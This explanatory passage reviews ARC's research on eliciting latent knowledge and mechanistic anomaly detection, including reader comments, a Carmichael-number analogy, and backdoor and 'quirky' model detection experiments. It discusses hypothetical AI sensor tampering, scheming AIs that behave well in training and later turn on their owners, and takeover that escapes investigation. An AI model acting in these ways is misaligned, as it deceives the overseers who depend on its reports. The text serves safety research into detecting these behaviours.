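The post got a modest response. Christiano also published it on the discussion site LessWrong, whose index of ELK posts showed it with 104 points and eight comments in mid-2026. The companion post had 138 points and 22 comments, and the original report, in which Christiano and colleagues posed the ELK problem in 2021, had 230 points and 90 comments. On the Alignment Forum, which shares posts with LessWrong but scores them separately, the glider post had 57 points and five of the comments were displayed.

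Most of the comments asked for clarification, as Ramana Kumar's did, or suggested small changes. One pointed out an extra zero in the rate of A-B patterns expected by chance, and the text now correctly gives 0.0001%. On ARC's Alignment Forum page, Daniel Dewey wrote that the strawberry section, then an appendix, had especially helped him see how the approach could solve some form of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI an objective that matches what people want. He recommended it even to readers who did not fully understand the rest. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed and saw no reason to call it an appendix, since that label would put people off reading it. Christiano was convinced and changed it.

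In a comment on the companion post, Vaniver raised a more substantial objection, several years before David Matolcsi's longer critique of mechanistic anomaly detection. Vaniver argued that ARC was treating the typical important case as an exception. Keeping a diamond in a vault preserves an existing situation, but people will often want AI to do something new, such as finding a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can treat. No one can check that the drug works "for the normal reason", because no drug has worked before. Vaniver allowed that there might be a normal reason for a patient to look healthy, but doubted that this would help with designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy.

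Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, even if the patient stays healthy for an unusual one. In the Game of Life analogy, the drug corresponds to the gun and the healthy patient to the glider. This answers the objection only if the latest-common-cause repair works, and Christiano said he was less confident in that strategy than in ARC's choice of what to study. He thought ELK was already hard and worth solving for situations that resemble the training data, and that there was probably little to say about unfamiliar situations until that was done. If the overall approach failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that ARC could not define "explanation" or could not find explanations for the behaviours that matter. He did not discuss the Dyson sphere, which is a harder example than the drug because there is no familiar observation, such as a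 healthy patient, to start from.

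## Whether the method carries over to trained AI models

The glider example depends on three things that a trained neural network does not provide. The scientists' model has a readable part for every cell in its world, Christiano supplies the explanation himself, and anyone with that explanation can easily check whether a glider caused a particular A-B pattern. ARC never relied on readable parts, but it needs explanations and a way to tell mechanisms apart, and has neither for trained networks.

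### Models without readable parts

A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and its representation of a diamond, if it has one, may be spread over many of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break such models down into parts that people can understand, but two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain a model completely. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

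This is less of a setback for ARC because people do not need to read its explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation written in a formal language, which an algorithm would take as input. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

But if an explanation is unreadable, nobody can spot an artificial split like the one about the four distant cells, so a formal rule would have to exclude such splits.

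### Finding the explanation

Christiano could write down the glider explanation because people have studied the Game of Life for decades. For a large network, a computer would have to find the explanation. In a companion post, ARC called this step quite difficult and saw a good chance that it was impossible, by its own plan or any other. ARC had some ideas, such as learning which features a network uses and working backwards from its output. In the examples where these ideas failed, ARC suspected that training could not produce an honest reporter either, even with correct labels.

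Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes ARC's research programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than 50-50. He draws some hope from mathematics, where people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments, finds far more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can find their explanations too.

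The search may have to happen while the network is being trained. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. Nobody could extract an explanation from a network scrambled this way. In his June 2026 overview of ARC's research, Michael Winer therefore proposes monitoring the training process and recording new structure as it appears in the weights.

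David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised a different problem in his 2025 critique. Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and anyone explaining GPT-2 has to accept this as a brute fact about its training data. But if they may also accept as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever people ask it to, their explanation will not reveal a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. The Life simulator avoids this problem because every A-B pattern follows from the starting cells and the rules.

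ARC hopes to score explanations by how well they account for what matters within a limited budget, rather than draw a sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. One commenter defended this by pointing out that ordinary training already makes such trade-offs, since a network memorises a president's name but can derive many facts about falling fruit from a general rule. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training rewards whatever improves predictions, whereas ARC needs a score that also ensures scheming gets explained, even when explaining it doesn't improve the model's performance.

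ARC's progress so far is on much simpler networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result on networks with random weights to part of the base case in a proof by induction. He expects the inductive step, which would cover what training adds, to be much harder. In a comment under his own post, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks (one has 432 parameters) trained on algorithmic tasks.

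### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Even if ARC had an explanation of every behaviour it cared about, it would still need an efficient way to check which mechanism was at work in a new case. Christiano's hardest example comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. You pick a random smaller number a, and n passes if aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every choice of a, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

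Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A product of distinct primes passes for every a exactly when, for each prime factor p,

p − 1 divides n − 1.

If n is prime, its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides itself. For 561, the condition holds because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

In Christiano's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to sensors that show smiling people, being prime corresponds to the people really being happy, and being a Carmichael number corresponds to sensor tampering. There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. Primality alone therefore explains more than 99.9% of the numbers in that range that always pass, which would meet the threshold in the glider example. But someone who knows only the Fermat test has no efficient way to check whether that explanation applies to a new, very large number.

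This becomes dangerous when an AI searches for a number with an additional property. If we ask for a multiple of 5 greater than 5 that always passes the Fermat test, no prime qualifies, and the search may return the Carmichael number 1105. One reader argued that this was a failure of capability, because a model that had never seen a Carmichael number would contain no information about them. Christiano replied that the model doesn't need this information, because it correctly predicts that 1105 will pass, and a search for numbers that pass can find it.

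Better tests exist, such as the Rabin-Miller test, which also checks the remainders when the exponent is repeatedly halved. For n = 561 and a = 2, the number 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, as it would if 561 were prime. So does 2²⁸⁰, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67, so 67² leaves remainder 1. If n is prime, only numbers with remainder 1 or n − 1 have a square with remainder 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

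The example is therefore not a true counterexample, which would need two clearly distinct mechanisms that produce the same result and that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently. Christiano knew of no such case. He worried about how someone would get from the Fermat test to a better one. Mathematicians found the better tests only in the 1970s, and training might lead a network to something like the Fermat test but never to anything stronger. He wanted an automatic procedure that could turn a model, an explanation and a short hint into a way of distinguishing the mechanisms.

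Christiano guessed that there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. His estimate was low because the principle would apply to every possible computation, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially when nobody has defined "distinct mechanism" precisely.

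If the principle is false, anomaly detection alone cannot solve ELK, and Christiano thought most other approaches to alignment would face the same difficulty. His alternatives were to make sensors harder to fool than the task is to do properly, or at least too hard to fool by accident. In the second case, one could search the part of the AI that proposes actions for signs of a deliberate attempt to fool the sensors, even if the part that predicts results cannot be used to distinguish fooled sensors from a task done properly.

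### Proposed experiments

The companion post also suggested tests for trained networks. One is a version of the glider problem on a 100 × 100 grid, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). The sensors are 50 diagonal cells apart, so a glider takes 200 steps to travel between them. An agent can insert gliders at the edge of the grid, and a network learns to predict both sensors' readings from the starting position and the inserted gliders.

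In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The task is to recognise new cases in which two gliders hit the sensors with the same delay. A successful detector could also help to choose actions, such as clearing debris from the path and sending a glider along it. Choosing actions looks harder, because a glider whose path has been specially cleared is one of the cases that may depend on the latest-common-cause repair.

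ARC expected this to be easy as a test of ELK. It saw little reason for a reporter that imitates human judgement to be easier to learn here than an honest one, so just training a network to tell the cases apart should work. Solving it with mechanistic anomaly detection looked much less trivial, and ARC thought such a solution would probably carry over to harder cases.

The cleanest test ARC proposed uses backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An attacker trains a model to do a normal task but to output very large numbers when the trigger is present. A defender who knows what normal inputs look like then has to recognise when a large output comes from the backdoor. A harder version could require the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. ARC would regard reliable wins by the defender as meaningful evidence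 that mechanisms inside a model can be told apart.

ARC also wanted examples that arise naturally in language models. For example, when a character in a story gives a wrong answer to a factual question, the model may have produced the same text either because it lacks the right answer or because it represents the character as not knowing it.

### Evidence from language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a related task on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt named one kind of character, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it named another kind, such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic and subjects such as city populations and the sentiment of a text. They used 16 names of each kind, because with only one of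 each, a detector could do well just by detecting the name.

The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. A good detector had to accept correct reasoning on unfamiliar, harder questions and flag the faulty rule without having seen any labelled examples of it.

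They scored the detectors by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
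| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector was effective across all models and tasks. Among detectors that saw only the trusted examples in advance, the best averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Giving detectors the unlabelled test data as well raised the best averages to 0.936 and 0.791. Access to the test data corresponds to a low-stakes setting, where developers can learn from failures as they occur and don't have to catch the first instance of tampering.

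Llama did worse partly because it had not learned the difference between the characters as well. But the detectors also did badly on city populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned the faulty rules for both. Johnston and colleagues suggested that detection might get harder as models are trained on more text, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The results most relevant to gliders come from questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. The best detector on Mistral scored 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 on questions where the answers differed. It was therefore detecting something not visible in the answer. This could have been the faulty rule, but it could also have been the kind of character named in the prompt, which differs even when the answers agree.

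The experiment doesn't test ARC's full proposal, because none of the detectors built an explanation and checked whether it applied. Most of them measured how unusual a model's internal activity was compared with the trusted examples. The results show that simple statistical methods can sometimes tell mechanisms apart but sometimes do no better than chance. An explanation-based method might do better, but nobody can run one on these models until the explanations exist.

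### When a new defence looks like tampering

Matolcsi also discusses the problem that a detector may flag a clever defence along with tampering. He imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, a kind of attack that never appeared in the training data. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defence and exclude sensor tampering.

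According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that such false alarms would happen but expected them only in outlandish situations. He suspected that a robber with a slightly different drill might be enough to cause one. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, because ARC had no working algorithm whose behaviour they could disagree about.

ARC's proposed answer relies on half-completed tampering, which tends to produce sensor readings that contradict one another. Suppose the AI protects the diamond honestly, and we use its predictive model to find out what the cameras would show if it carried out only some of its planned actions. If nobody locks the door, the diamond may disappear, but then every camera shows an empty pedestal. If the AI instead plans to doctor two cameras and we remove one of those actions, one camera shows a diamond and the other does not. A plan would therefore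 be suspicious if carrying out only part of it led to such a contradiction.

Matolcsi thought this was clever and might be useful in some cases, but he had several doubts. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible subsets, although he expected an efficient search to deal with that. A more serious problem is that the AI could hire people to doctor the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If we remove some of the steps in hiring them, they may never start, and the cameras will still agree.

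ARC proposed removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. One could then drop "the hired people doctor the second camera" and keep the statement about the first. Matolcsi never understood how this would work for honest plans. The explanation of a successful defence depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he did not know whether the predicted pictures would remain consistent without that fact. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the proposal.

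The test can also flag an honest AI. If the robber is trying to doctor the cameras and the AI is defending them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves only some cameras protected, so their readings contradict each other. ARC recognised this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

Matolcsi was also unsure that MAD would catch a scheming AI, one that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. The hope in the companion post was to detect a change of mechanism when such an AI stops cooperating. In training, its decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers vary with its beliefs about the world. Later, its answers vary with what helps its plan. But one could also describe the AI as acting for the same reason throughout, which is to gain more power in the long run. On that description, nothing unusual happens when it turns on its owners. Whether MAD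 works here depends on how finely an explanation divides up reasons, much as the glider detector depended on what counted as a separate mechanism.

### ARC's priorities in 2026

By 2026, ARC was concentrating on predicting what a network does without running it on sample inputs. Under the plan in Winer's overview of 9 June 2026, ARC would record structure as a network learns it, use that structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and then train the network to lower the estimate. Testing on samples can miss a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, or one that a model produces only after testing ends. An estimate based on the model's workings might catch either.

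MAD remains optional in this plan. Winer wrote that he could not begin to say how it would work, and he did not get the sense that anyone else at ARC could either. He still thought it could be useful for catching hacked cameras, which an estimate of how often things look bad would not detect.

ARC's other public work from 2026 has the same emphasis. Besides the result on random networks, ARC extended its methods to other estimation problems. It also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

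In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to make this work for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He expects that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. (He also advises the US government, and the OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board.)

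Christiano still holds the idea behind the glider post. He writes in a footnote that explanations should also help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what people observe. ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

Christiano's replies to readers suggest that the method would be needed when estimating what people would observe is not enough. He said an explanation of a chess program should make it possible to estimate how often the program wins without playing the games. If the program stopped trying to win in certain positions, the estimate for those positions would fall, even though the word "trying" would appear nowhere in the output. For a more dangerous AI, one could estimate the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. That estimate should rise sharply when the AI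 starts trying to take over, unless it could do so without any investigation detecting it. Christiano suggested asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thought a good answer would provide most of what ARC wants but would still be far from completely reliable. At some point, he thought, researchers would have to work out how to refer to the causes of their observations as well as the observations themselves.
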